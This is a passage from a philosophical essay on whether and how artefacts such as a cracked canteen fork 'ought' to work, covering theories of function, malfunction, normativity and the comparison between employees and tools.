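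A standard can come from something other than function. Thomson herself thinks that a beefsteak tomato ought to be big and fat, though she denies that beefsteak tomatoes are a kind with a function. *On the multiplicity of artifacts* (Moroni and De Franco, 2025) describes recesses in the walls of churches and public buildings in medieval Italian towns such as Modena and Bologna that served as compulsory templates for the size and shape of bricks and tiles. A brick that didn't fit the recess was not as it ought to be, even if it would have held up a wall for centuries. The town set that standard, but no town has set one for the canteen's forks, so theirs has to come from somewhere else.

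### What gives a fork its function

A theory of function that supports a functional ought has to separate what a fork is for from what it merely happens to do. It also has to allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to perform a function it still has. Philosophers call a function that a thing keeps despite such a failure its proper function.

One group of theories looks to history. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, gives the version that Larry Wright published in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if

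(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Microwave ovens meet Wright's two conditions for having a function. They are there because they heat food, and hot food is a consequence of their being there. Wright meant the conditions to cover living things as well. Hearts pump blood and make a beating sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function. Similarly, forks are in the canteen's drawer because they hold food, not because they glint, so holding food is their function.

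Condition (b) fails when we apply it to the cracked fork alone, because holding beef can't be a consequence of the fork's being there if the fork can't hold beef. To get the right answer, we have to read X as forks in general, which do tend to hold food, and count the cracked fork as one of them.

Ruth Millikan's theory handles this better because it defines function by a thing's history. A thing has a proper function if it comes from a line of things that were reproduced because of what they did, whether or not it can do the same now. Burelli illustrates the idea with a mule's heart. Mules are sterile, so a mule's heart never contributes to reproduction, but its function is still to pump blood, because that is why earlier hearts were reproduced. A microwave that never worked is still for heating food, even if its owner uses it for storage. Our fork came from a line of moulds that people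 kept copying because forks of that shape hold food, so its function is still to hold food despite the crack in its handle.

A thing's history also determines whether it is malfunctioning or has lost its function. A blinded animal's eyes are still for seeing, so they are malfunctioning. But if a species has lived in dark caves for long enough, its leftover eyes are no longer for seeing, and nothing is wrong with them when they don't see. Similarly, most sleeve buttons on cheap jackets have never undone. They are now for show, so the jacket isn't defective.

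A fork belongs to the line of copied forks because it was made from the same pattern, even if it turns out badly. This answers the possible objection that people copied forks that held, so a fork that doesn't hold lacks that history. It is also why Karen Neander, whom Burelli quotes, says that a natural function brings with it a standard that a thing could fail to meet "even chronically".

New inventions are harder for theories of this sort to explain. The first fork and the first jet engine weren't copies of anything. In 2003 Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes used such cases as part of a challenge to historical theories of artefacts. Millikan can say that a new device takes its function from its maker's purpose, and on Wright's conditions the inventor's idea can explain why the thing is there. These answers are sensible, but they rely mostly on what people intended and little on selection.

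### Functions without a past

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed defining a part's function without reference to its history, as whatever the part contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping helps explain how the circulation carries oxygen around the body, so pumping is its function in that explanation. This definition suits much of what scientists and engineers do. To find out how an unfamiliar machine works, they look at what its parts do, and they usually don't need to know who built it.

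We can treat the diner, her plate and her cutlery as the system that includes the fork. This system can move lunch from the plate to her mouth, and a fork contributes by holding the food on the way. The cracked fork can still hold rice, so it has a function when she eats rice, and it performs that function. It can't hold beef, so it contributes nothing to moving beef, and on Cummins's theory it then has no function that it could be failing to perform.

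Causal role therefore has trouble serving as a source of the functional ought. The theory bases a thing's function on an ability, so a thing that loses the ability also loses the function, and there is no longer a standard it fails to meet. The theory also counts too many things as functions. If someone wanted to explain how the canteen keeps the local dry cleaner in business, dropping beef on shirts would count as a function of the cracked fork. Cummins can answer that functions are relative to what we are trying to explain, and that this explanation is a silly one. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't give the diner grounds to complain about the fork.

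A defender of causal role could say that the cracked fork fails to make the contribution that forks normally make. I think this is the best reply available, but it relies on a comparison with other forks, so we need to know which forks and what "normally" means.

### Designers, users and plans

Houkes and Vermaas's theory centers on use plans. A use plan is a series of actions that includes handling an object and is meant to achieve a goal. For a fork, the plan is roughly to hold it by the handle, spear the food and lift. People can ascribe a function to an object if they have good grounds to believe that it has some capacity and that the plan works partly because of this capacity. The designers must also have picked the object for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

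Use plans are a good way to distinguish malfunction from other kinds of disappointment. Franssen points out that a plan includes the circumstances and skills it needs, often without stating them. A clinical thermometer is useless in an oven, and an electric drill does nothing without a live socket, but neither is malfunctioning. A fork is no good for clear soup, but that isn't a fault in the fork, because no plan for using forks includes soup. The plan does include eating beef, so if the handle snaps while someone is doing that, the fork has failed at something it was for.

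The requirement of good grounds causes a small problem. A diner who has seen the crack no longer has grounds to believe that this fork can hold beef, so on a strict reading the fork would lose its function and she would have no basis for complaining about it. The obvious solution is to use what the designers had grounds to believe about forks made to this pattern. The fork then keeps its function, and the crack is a defect.

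In practice, we often seem to classify a tool by what it was designed to be. Franssen once owned nail scissors so badly made that they were nearly useless, but they were still nail scissors. Many of the first jet engines blew up or collapsed soon after ignition, and people still called them jet engines. A trick cigar, by contrast, wasn't designed to be a cigar, so nothing is wrong with it when it explodes.

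Recent work on kinds of artefact mostly keeps this priority for the maker. Moroni and De Franco take an artefact's main function to be, at first sight, the one its maker intended. They quote Houkes's remark that you can stand on a chair or bar a door with it, but sitting on it has a privileged status. They add that the thing must also have a structure that could do the job. For example, someone who makes an ordinary sorghum broom is making a broom even if he believes he is making a means of air transport.

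An object seems to malfunction only if it doesn't work but belongs to a design that could have worked. Franssen imagines being handed a contraption that is supposed to be a new type of corkscrew. If nobody can open a bottle with it, including the designer, we might say that it isn't a corkscrew at all. But if the designer can show that this copy has a missing or misshapen part, then the design is a corkscrew, possibly quite a good one, and the copy is malfunctioning.

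### Comparing a fork with normal forks

Jesse Hughes, who also studies how people reason about tools, defines a malfunctioning item as one that can't perform as well as normal items of its type. Hughes bases what is normal on how things of that type are supposed to do their job. The average item may not be normal in this sense. If the canteen's dishwasher cracked every fork in the building, all the forks would be malfunctioning, even though each would be typical of the forks in the drawer. A normal carpenter's hammer has a handle at roughly a right angle to its head, and the head can hit things without breaking or flying off. People know this even though few of them have seen a written specification for a hammer.

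The definition also shows why one failure may prove very little. A single failure proves that something is wrong only if normal items always succeed. When normal items sometimes fail, even many failures leave some doubt. Suppose that a normal fork, in normal hands, drops one piece of beef in twenty. A fork that drops three in a row might still be normal, but the chance of a normal fork doing that is 1 in 8,000, so most people would replace it.

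Whether a tool is malfunctioning depends on the type we compare it with. Suppose a supplier sends out ten thousand forks of a new model, and a design mistake makes every handle crack at the first firm push. Each fork does as well as the others of its model, so if the model is the type, none of them is malfunctioning. Compared with forks in general, they all are. Franssen says that one could hardly apply the word "malfunction" to a whole type, because it is difficult to see how people could go on identifying and selling something as a fork if not one copy worked. We could instead call the model bad. Either way, to decide what has gone wrong, we have to settle which type the fork belongs to, the same choice that caused trouble over the paper knife.

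It is also unclear what should count as performing well. Hughes notes that Franssen's account of malfunction, which is based on a user's reasons, covers a car that runs perfectly but pollutes too much. If the only test were whether the car gets people where they are going, nothing would be wrong with it. Similarly, I would call a fork defective if it holds beef but cuts the diner's lip. If that is right, "holds food" is only shorthand for the full standard.

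### The stone and the sugar cube

Taylor accepted the objection that her "ought" would apply to a rock, so long as she is using the rock as a tool. Franssen would disagree, at least if the "ought" means that the rock can malfunction. He holds that natural objects can't malfunction, and that artefacts can't either when we use them for something other than their purpose.

He imagines trying to open a tin of paint with a Phillips screwdriver that won't go under the lid, or with a stick that breaks. Neither is a malfunctioning paint-tin opener. If failing at a task were enough to make something a malfunctioning tool for that task, a sugar cube would be a malfunctioning aeroplane, since it fails to fly him from Amsterdam to Dublin. We should say instead that the stick is unsuitable for opening paint tins, which is a judgment about whether to use it and doesn't imply that it is faulty.

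Suppose a camper who has forgotten her mallet carefully chooses a stone to drive in a tent peg. The stone works well for six blows and cracks on the seventh. Franssen uses nearly the same case and observes that we don't easily say that our hammer is broken, as we would if the handle of a real hammer had snapped.

The sugar cube doesn't quite settle this case, because it never flew, whereas the stone did drive the peg for a while. That difference might suggest that a thing malfunctions when it loses the ability to do a job, but a microwave that has been faulty from the factory never had the ability. A thing can also lose an ability without malfunctioning, as a block of ice does when it holds a door open and then melts.

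Taylor could exclude the sugar cube in a different way. She speaks of treating the rock as a tool, and someone who sits on a sugar cube and waits for take-off is arguably not treating it as a tool, because nobody could reasonably expect it to work. The camper did reasonably expect the stone to work. So we might say an improvised tool ought to do whatever its user reasonably expects of it.

To test this, suppose the camper sees a pale seam running through the stone and thinks it will probably split, but she uses it because it is starting to rain and there isn't another stone on the site. It splits. I doubt she would say that it ought to have held, because she didn't expect it to. She might say so of the first stone, which looked sound, but she would be using the predictive "ought", meaning that the stone had seemed likely to hold. The diner who has seen the crack in her fork doesn't expect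 it to hold either, but she can still say that it ought to have held. So the fork has a standard that doesn't depend on what its user expects, and the stone doesn't seem to have one.

This is a judgment about what people would say, and others might disagree. It is also consistent with part of Taylor's view. As with the rock and the walnut, the camper's purpose is enough to make "the stone ought to drive the peg in" a good sentence. But the standard is only what the camper wants done, so when the stone splits, that is bad for her but not a fault in the stone.

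Thomson's treatment of "good" helps explain why the case feels close. She notices that a thing can be good in some respect, such as being good for use in making cheesecake, without thereby being a good member of any kind. The stone was good for driving in pegs, and may have been better than a cheap mallet. Franssen says the same of a sharp splinter of glass that cuts rope better than a pocketknife. On Thomson's account, though, a thing *ought* to do something only if failing to do it would make it a defective member of some kind. Neither the stone nor the splinter belongs to a kind that would make it defective, so we can praise their usefulness but have no grounds to find fault with them.

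The theories of function don't all agree with this. On Cummins's theory, the stone has a function while it is driving the peg and loses it when it splits, so it doesn't malfunction. That is the verdict we want, but he reaches it by the same reasoning that gave the wrong verdict on the fork. Millikan's theory gives the stone no function of its own, since it isn't a copy of anything, though it might derive one from the camper's intention. Wright's conditions are the most favourable to Taylor. After the first few blows, the stone is in the camper's hand because it drives pegs, and driven pegs are a consequence of its being there. On this reading, the conditions give the stone a function within a minute of the camper picking it up. I think this is a reason to read them more strictly, but someone who shares Taylor's view could take it as support.

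The line between the two cases isn't sharp. Burelli describes taking a thin rock, honing its edge and fixing it to a wooden shaft. The result is a knife, and if its maker is clumsy and it won't cut anything, it is a very bad knife. There are many steps between that and the camper's stone. She might take the stone home and keep it in the bag with the pegs. She might wrap tape around one end for a grip, or lend it to a friend and explain which face to hit with. By the third summer, "that stone ought to be able to manage a tent peg" would no longer sound like just a forecast. Moroni and De Franco report that some scholars speak of "improvised functions" when users give an object a new purpose, and it seems reasonable to think that an improvised function can become a proper one. Burelli's example of polar bears is a biological parallel. If a bear born with too many sweat glands were moved to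 the equator, the glands would help it at once, but on the historical theory they would acquire the function of cooling only in later generations, once the trait had spread because it cooled the bears.

The objection about the rock fails because a functional ought doesn't apply to just anything that someone picks up. The object must have a design, a line of copies, or at least a settled practice of use, and a fork has all three. The objection would succeed against a view on which the user's passing purpose was enough.

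### Having a standard and caring about it

All this helps us say when there is a standard for a thing and whether the thing meets it, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care. Burelli argues that functions are a real source of norms, but he says these norms are independent of morality and can conflict with it. His examples include assassins.

Finlay quotes a chess example from Thomson. Suppose that hundreds of people will die unless you move your bishop horizontally. The rules clearly forbid the move, but Thomson thinks it would be silly to conclude that you are still obligated to obey them.

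Geach thought that calling something a good fork influences a person's choice only if she wants a fork. He made an exception for calling human acts good or bad, because everyone has to choose how to act, while a person can eat without a fork.

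## Whether an "ought" about a tool gives anyone a reason

A diner can agree that her fork ought to hold food and still see no reason to do anything. Some philosophers would say that this "ought" isn't normative at all, because they think norms concern what someone has reason to do, and a fork never has a reason to do anything.

Vaesen describes two versions of this view. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, thinks that anything normative is normative because of its connection with reasons. He borrows the logician Georg Henrik von Wright's list of four elements that every norm has: an "ought", the people it applies to, the act it requires of them, and the circumstances in which they must do it. The sentence "A fork ought to hold food when someone lifts it" has an "ought", some circumstances and something like an act, but it applies to a fork instead of people.

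The ethicist Jonathan Dancy defines the normative as the difference that facts make to what someone should do, believe or want. According to Vaesen, this view implies that "a knife ought to be sharp" isn't normative by itself. It becomes normative if it counts in favour of some action, for instance by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives.

Raz and Dancy can accept that there is a standard for forks and that the cracked fork fails it, but they deny that the standard places the fork under a norm. Someone who thinks the fork's "ought" is normative could reply that the reason belongs to the person using the fork, or to the people who make forks and look after them. She could also deny that a norm has to give anyone a reason.

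### The user's reasons

Franssen adopts Dancy's definition and tries to fit tools into it. He takes judgments about a tool to be about what its features give people reason to do. He writes K for a kind of tool and "K-ing" for using it as intended, so if K is a drill, K-ing is drilling. Slightly simplified, his analyses are these:

- "x is a good K" means that x has features that give anyone who wants the result of K-ing a reason to use x for K-ing.
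- "x is a malfunctioning K" means that x has features that give a person a reason not to use x for K-ing.
- "x is a K" means that x has features, such as its design history, that give a person a reason to believe this: if she wants the result of K-ing, she has a reason to use x for it.

Franssen adds conditions to the first analysis because a good car doesn't give a twelve-year-old a reason to drive herself to school. The user must know how to use the thing and be able to use it, and the circumstances must be right.

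The words "for K-ing" matter in the second. A burnt-out iron makes a good paperweight, perhaps even a better one than a working iron, because nobody will need to take it off the papers to press a shirt. So its owner may have no reason to stop using it, though she has a reason not to iron with it.

The reason not to use a malfunctioning tool need not be conclusive. Franssen imagines that Jack is about to rob a bank and finds that his gun has jammed. It may still be wise for him to take it, since waving it about will probably be enough. Jill, whose gun has also jammed, wants to kill her boss. She could still point it at him and hope that he dies of fright. Only someone who needs to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason not to use a jammed gun.

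The third analysis concerns belief because a thing can be a fork and still be useless. In another of Franssen's examples, a man goes to the station to meet a friend, unaware that the friend has missed the train. On the facts he has no reason to go, but he is justified in going. A diner who picks up the cracked fork to eat beef, without having seen the crack, is in much the same position.

This approach explains why the state of a fork matters to people without saying that the fork has reasons. But it has trouble explaining what is wrong with a fork that breaks. Franssen also analyses the judgment that something isn't a K and wouldn't serve as one, and says that this too gives a person a reason not to use the thing for K-ing. So the diner has the same kind of reason not to eat her beef with the cracked fork as not to eat it with a candle. Franssen says that the two objects differ in their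 history, because somebody designed the fork for eating. That seems right, but it means that the user's reason not to use either object doesn't explain why the fork is faulty and the candle merely unsuitable.

Franssen treats sentences with "ought" separately. If "ought" refers to what the balance of someone's reasons supports, he thinks "the fork ought to hold" is a category mistake when taken literally, because artefacts don't act for reasons. He suggests the speaker really means that she is justified in expecting the fork to hold in the circumstances. The testing that went into the design might justify this expectation, or a promise from the maker, the shop or a repairer might.

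Vaesen's driver with the flat battery is a problem for this suggestion. He has no evidence that the car will start, and presumably nobody promised him that it would after a night with the headlights on, yet he can say that it ought to. Franssen's analysis mentions circumstances, so Franssen could reply that the driver is justified in expecting the car to start when the battery is charged. This works fairly well for the car, but for the fork the circumstances would have to include a sound handle, and we would need to know what forks are for to say what counts as sound.

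### The maker's and keeper's reasons

In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. One of his examples of the first sort is that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. The rule doesn't require chimes to have a concept of a quarter hour, and they have none. But Sellars thought it implies that people ought to make the chimes do this, other things being equal and where possible.

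Philosophers usually bring up this distinction when they discuss the rules of language, as Giromini (2023) observes in *Deberes de ser*, but it also suits forks well. If forks ought to hold food, manufacturers ought to make forks that do, and the canteen ought to throw out the ones that don't. The distinction also fits Sellars's general view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, that norms depend on principles and standards that people establish collectively.

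This approach makes better sense of complaints. When the handle snaps, the diner is likely to complain to someone. Since a buyer can treat what the makers say about a tool as a promise, Franssen thinks the makers are morally obliged to have good grounds for saying it. But if someone uses a cardboard box as a chair and it collapses, he can blame only himself.

Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, gives blame a larger role. He argues that a tool's proper function provides "institutional reasons" for using it in one way rather than another. These reasons don't rule out other uses, and people often admire an inventive one, but whether a use is proper affects who is to blame for a failure. If a car won't start when its owner uses it properly, she may blame the manufacturer or the mechanic who last repaired it. If she stands on a swivel chair to reach a shelf and falls off, she can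 blame only herself, even though people often stand on chairs.

In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, De Ridder (2006) compares two complaints about the same car. It has started every morning for a year, and the monotonous sound of driving has regularly sent a child to sleep. One day it doesn't start, and the owner says it ought to have. Another day the child stays awake, and she says the car ought to have sent him to sleep. Past experience supports both complaints. But De Ridder thinks the first has more force, because competent engineers designed the car to be driven. She could have made that complaint on the day she bought the car.

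### An old car and an adding machine

Vaesen thinks that some "oughts" about tools aren't about anyone's conduct, and he offers a worn-out car as an example. The example doesn't undermine Franssen's account of malfunction, because a car that won't start gives people a reason not to rely on it to get to work, even if nobody is to blame.

The old car doesn't refute Sellars's version of the approach based on makers and keepers, because that version doesn't imply that whenever a thing fails, some person has failed too. Sellars says only that, other things being equal, people ought to bring about what ought to be where they can, and no manufacturer can build a car that never wears out.

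It is also debatable whether a worn-out thing is malfunctioning. Franssen finds it odd to say that a disposable lighter malfunctions when it runs out of fuel, because everyone understood from the start that it would. De Ridder notes that someone might argue that wearing out is part of a light bulb's function, since manufacturers apparently design bulbs to stop working after a certain number of hours. He considers this a quibble about words and maintains that a worn-out bulb's function is still to give light. If he is right, Vaesen's old car still ought to start, even if nobody did anything wrong.

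Thumbscrews are a harder case for Sellars. A thumbscrew ought to hurt, in the functional sense, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to make sure that thumbscrews hurt. Sellars could say that other things are never equal in cases of torture. It seems more natural to say that his implication holds only for standards that people still have reason to uphold. People have reason to keep clocks accurate, but not to keep thumbscrews in working order. So not every functional "ought" implies a duty for makers or keepers.

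In Vaesen's own account, the norm applies to the thing itself. He takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which engineers design a computer to add numbers. To predict what it will do, we can ignore its wiring and assume that it does what they designed it for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "design stance". Vaesen says that if the machine is to count as an adder, it ought to give eleven when someone enters seven and four. He thinks the same pattern applies to people, who ought to act in certain ways, given their beliefs and desires, if they are to count as rational.

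The phrase "count as an adder" causes a problem. Suppose the machine wrongly gives twelve. If it has to add correctly to count as an adder, it isn't an adder at all, just as a four-sided figure isn't a triangle. But Vaesen wants to be able to call it a bad or malfunctioning adder. In his conclusion, he says instead that a thing that doesn't do what it ought to do fails to be a *well-functioning* thing of its type. This solves the problem but leaves him with a rather weak claim, that a machine has to add to work well as an adding machine. Raz and Dancy could agree with that and still say that it gives nobody a reason.

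Vaesen doesn't insist that norms for artefacts are "genuinely normative". He thinks that talking about such norms helps us understand engineering, and that we can settle their status once we have a complete theory of normativity. He also pokes fun at his opponents for saying that facts "favour" actions or "speak" to us, and asks how a fact could do either. He is right to ask for an explanation, but his question doesn't show that forks are subject to norms.

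Even if the norm applies to the adding machine, we wouldn't find it by taking the machine apart, because it depends on what the machine is for. A machine that gives twelve for seven plus four is a faulty adder, but it might be a good device for adding two numbers and then one more.

De Ridder makes a similar point against Peter Kroes, who argued that explanations of how artefacts work are special because they have to account for a function, and functions involve norms. Kroes's example is the Newcomen steam engine, which drove pumps. Steam takes up far more room than water, so when it condenses in a closed cylinder it leaves a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushes the piston down, which moves a large beam. This explains why the engine *can* drive a pump, but as Kroes himself points out, it doesn't follow that the engine is *for* driving pumps.

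Kroes suggested closing the gap with a rule of action: "To drive a water pump, use a Newcomen engine." De Ridder replied that one could equally well derive the rule "To smash a loudspeaker, use an electric guitar," even though smashing loudspeakers isn't what guitars are for.

De Ridder concludes that Kroes was trying to explain both why driving pumps is the engine's function and how the engine drives them. We have to mention designers, users or history to explain why that is its function. But we can explain how the engine drives the pumps with only physics and a description of the parts, without knowing what the engine was for and without using an "ought".

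The explanation can include an "ought" when the machine breaks. If a mechanic says that a light ought to come on when she presses a switch, she is describing how the machine was supposed to work. De Ridder thinks the "ought" in her explanation comes from the machine's function. She could also say what would have happened if the machine had been working properly, but she would still need to know what "properly" means. By contrast, De Ridder thinks an engineer's claim that an iron bar ought not to buckle under a certain pressure rests on ordinary scientific evidence, as does a physicist's claim about how a photon ought to behave.

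### MUST and SHOULD

Engineers also write requirements for machines, and these raise the same issue about who has to comply. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its internet standards in numbered documents called RFCs. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), also known as RFC 2119, defines the words used for requirements in these standards.

"MUST" marks an absolute requirement of the specification. "SHOULD" is weaker because there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and carefully weigh the full implications first.

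A standard might say that a mail server MUST answer every greeting and SHOULD answer within a second. Both requirements seem to be about the server. An engineer can test whether a server meets the first without asking who wrote the software or why, so "MUST" works much like Vaesen's "ought" about the adding machine. But the definition of "SHOULD" requires someone to weigh the implications of answering late, which an ordinary mail server can't do. The definition makes sense only if it is for the people who write the software or decide how to run it.

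Bradner's definition of "MAY" describes a choice made by vendors and then places a requirement on their software. He says one vendor may include an optional feature because its market requires it, while another leaves it out. He then says that an implementation without the feature MUST be prepared to work with one that has it.

He also tells standards writers to use these words sparingly. They may use "MUST" only where it is necessary for programs to work together or to limit harmful behaviour, and they shouldn't use it to force a particular method on programmers when neither purpose requires it. So although a test for "MUST" checks only the software, the requirement must have a reason, and that reason depends on what people need from the software.

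In 2017 Barry Leiba wrote an update, which the task force now publishes together with Bradner's text. He wrote that the words have their special meanings only in capitals, and that a text can be normative without them. The second point is roughly what we found with forks, where "the handle bears two kilograms" can set a standard just as "the handle shall bear two kilograms" can.

Suppose a programmer writes a mail server for her own amusement, and it ignores every third greeting. This violates the standard for mail servers, but she may have no reason to change it. If she sells it to a hospital as a server that meets the standard, she has an excellent reason to change it. The server fails the same requirement in both cases, so the requirement alone can't give her that reason.

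### Correctness and authority

Philippa Foot described the same gap in etiquette. *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) uses the rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule still applies to a guest who thinks it is silly and doesn't care about it, and he breaks it if he writes "I'd love to come." But it doesn't follow that he had any reason to obey it. Foot argued, controversially, that morality may be like etiquette in this respect.

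Philosophers have several pairs of names for this distinction. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, cites Tristram McPherson's work for the labels "formal" and "robust". Even a shopping list has formal normativity, since we can check a trolley's contents against it, but only robust normativity has authority.

The fork's "ought" is formal, and it can't have authority over the fork because nothing can have authority over a fork. It can matter a good deal to people, but only because of a further fact about them, such as the diner's wish to eat or the manufacturer's promise.

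Franssen's example of a public litter basket may look like an exception. He thinks we can call the basket morally good, meaning that its features give a person a moral reason to encourage its use, whatever she wants. This would be an authoritative reason that depends on facts about an artefact, but it also depends on why litter matters, and it is a reason for people. Franssen sees no general connection between how well a tool works and the moral reasons for or against using it.

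Finlay doubts that formal normativity is fake in the way that a fake gun is. We use words such as "ought", "right" and "wrong" for both formal and authoritative normativity, which suggests that they have something in common. When a teacher marks an exam answer wrong, she isn't pretending that the pupil had an authoritative duty to give another one. If Finlay is right, the dispute between Vaesen and the philosophers who reserve norms for agents is partly about how widely to use the word "normative".

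Finlay thinks that formal and robust judgments can be about exactly the same facts, such as whether something serves an end or conforms to a rule. A judgment is robust because the person making it wants the end or accepts the rule as a guide to conduct. On this view, a committed mafioso makes robust judgments about his obligations to the family. Someone who doesn't care about morality makes merely formal moral judgments, even if she says the same things as everyone else.

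This would explain why the "ought" said of a fork can seem urgent to one person and idle to another, even when both apply the same standard. They differ in what they want. A hungry diner who says that her fork ought to hold wants it to hold, while a curator who says the same of a fork in a display case may not care whether anyone eats with it.

The mafioso shows why many philosophers won't accept this as an account of authority. His commitment to the family's rules doesn't seem to settle whether he really ought to do what it demands. The theory does help with tools, though, because it separates the wants of the person making a judgment from those of the person or thing being judged. A fork has no wants, so a judgment about it can be connected only with the wants of the person making it. But when the manager says that the canteen worker ought to serve lunch at noon, the worker may want something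 else.

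## What changes when the tool is an employee

Taylor compares using a fork with giving commands to an employee, although forks can't take commands. But a canteen needs forks that work and staff who do their jobs, and people compared workers with tools long before Taylor did.

### Living tools and mere means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls a slave a living tool and a tool a lifeless slave. He applies the idea more broadly in the *Politics*, where a helmsman's rudder is a lifeless tool and his lookout is a living one. He adds that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen wouldn't need assistants and masters wouldn't need slaves. On this view, the user wants cloth, and it hardly matters whether a person or a thing makes it.

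Users often do think this way. Schulz-Schaeffer (2016), in *The position fields of technology*, describes the "dumb waiter", a piece of furniture that came into use in English middle-class households in the eighteenth century. It kept dishes, drinks and cutlery within reach, so no servant had to wait at table. People recommended it partly because it stopped servants from overhearing intimate conversations.

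Aristotle says that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any people who can share in a system of law or make an agreement. This is hard to reconcile with his defence of slavery. It also points to a difference between a worker and a fork, since a worker can agree to the arrangement.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argues that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. This rule allows us to treat people as means, as when a passenger uses the bus driver to get to work and the driver uses the passengers to earn a living. Agreement matters to the rule, as one of Kant's examples of breaking it shows. A man borrows money on a promise that he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to the plan, because it works only if he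 doesn't know about it.

Hiring someone doesn't have to break Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The canteen worker knows what the manager wants from her, has her own purpose in taking the job, and can turn it down. The manager would break the rule if he lied to her about the hours, or if he cared about her safety only because accidents delay lunch.

Agreement can't be the whole difference between an employee and a living tool, though, because people have also agreed to become slaves. *Authority and Agreement* (Owens 2026) mentions people who sold themselves into slavery or accepted it to escape execution. Owens thinks slavery and employment differ in kind because they serve different interests. Slavery serves the master's interest in dominating another person, and it deprives the slave of any independent standing. An employer doesn't own her staff as she owns her tools.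 Her authority over them is there to make the firm run well, so it doesn't extend to matters unrelated to the firm.

### People as parts of a system

Engineers face a practical version of the same comparison when they decide what belongs to a system. In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) propose including everything that the system needs to perform its intended function and that someone can design. A viewer isn't part of a television, because it keeps working when the viewer leaves the room. But an aeroplane needs a pilot, so the pilot is part of the system and has a function within it.

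Engineers could replace the pilot with an autopilot, but it would be absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers". By this test the canteen worker is part of the canteen, as the ovens are, and the diners aren't. A machine could serve the lunch, but there would be no point in building one to eat it. (Someone who drives her own car is both a part of the system and its user.)

So far this supports Taylor, since a functional ought can apply to a system's human parts as well as its hardware. But nobody designs the human parts, and Kroes and colleagues say that training can at most "redesign" them. Franssen's lecture slides, *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen* (2015), add that designers specify only the operators' roles, and that the system's owner later finds people to fill them. KIVI, the Dutch engineers' society, summarizes his lecture as saying that people are never identical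 to their roles and usually have several at once.

Tools, like people, can have several roles. Schulz-Schaeffer points out that a dumb waiter is also a kind of table. When a tool's roles conflict, a person decides between them, as when the canteen needs the same table for the salads and for propping open the door. The worker has to decide for herself what to do when her shift clashes with collecting her son from school. Guarino, Bottazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Open Ontology-Driven Sociotechnical Systems*, observe that even carefully trained operators may not follow the rules of their role, because those rules compete with others that guide their behaviour.

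Designers depend on this, though an engineer might also see it as a defect in the human components. Franssen discusses the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, which killed 71 people. Both aircraft carried a device that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, and then their device issued an instruction to climb. They followed the controller, while the other crew followed their device's instruction to descend.

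Both crews did what some part of the system told them to do. The instructions conflicted, so if a pilot's role was to follow instructions, it did not clearly settle what the pilot ought to do. Franssen concludes that an operator's task is to do what the design requires and also to rescue the system when the design proves inadequate. Rescuing the system is an odd function for a tool, because the operator can do it only by judging that the instructions are wrong, which requires a point of view partly outside the system.

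People inside a system can also change it. Kroes and colleagues think this breaks decisively with traditional engineering, in which designers work from outside the system. They also doubt that a large system such as an airport has one well-defined function, because the people involved disagree about what it is for and usually none of them can impose an answer. Even in a simpler system such as a canteen, the owner may think it exists to make money while the diners think it exists to feed them. The worker's duties, in the functional sense of "ought", can depend on which of them is right.

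### From a role to an obligation

Some philosophers have hoped to derive what a person ought to do from the fact that she has a certain role. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre credits the logician Arthur Prior with an argument that seems to do this in one step: he is a sea-captain, so he ought to do whatever a sea-captain ought to do. The premise looks factual, the conclusion contains an "ought", and the argument is valid.

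It is also rather cheap. Spelled out, it has this form:

*a* is an F. Therefore, for any act V, if every F ought to V, then *a* ought to V.

That inference is valid whatever F stands for, even "left-handed person". But we can't use it to work out what the captain ought to do without adding a premise, such as that sea-captains ought to look after their passengers, and this premise already contains an "ought".

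MacIntyre thinks "watch", "farmer" and "sea-captain" are functional concepts, which we define by what we characteristically expect such a thing or person to do. If a watch is wildly inaccurate, it follows that it is a bad watch. If a farmer gets better yields than anyone else in the district and takes better care of the soil, it follows that he is a good farmer. *MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* (2015) explains that he believes "man" was once a functional concept too, and stopped being one when people began to think of the individual as existing before and apart from all roles.

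Vallicella objects in *After MacIntyre* that the premise about the watch isn't purely factual if it already includes a standard for judging watches. This seems right as a defence of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", but it doesn't affect the comparison with the fork, since "fork" supplies a standard too. A captain who abandons his passengers is a bad captain, so MacIntyre's argument gives us a functional ought for people in roles. It doesn't yet give the captain a reason to be a good captain, just as belonging to what Thomson calls a kind doesn't give a burglar a reason to be a good burglar.

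In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon tries to supply the reason. He defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role gives it its force. People take on a job by signing up for it, and they accept its duties as a package without agreeing to each one. Nobody signs up to be a daughter, so for roles like that Hardimon asks whether the role is "reflectively acceptable", which means stepping back and asking whether people ought to occupy it.

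The obvious objection is that the worker can also step back from her job and ask why she should keep it. If she should keep it because she promised, her obligation seems to come from the promise. If she should keep it because canteens do some good, her obligation seems to come from that good. Either way, the role determines what she has to do, but something else makes it binding. This is clearer with a bad role. A man who has signed up as a torturer's assistant knows exactly what the post requires, but he has no obligation to do it.

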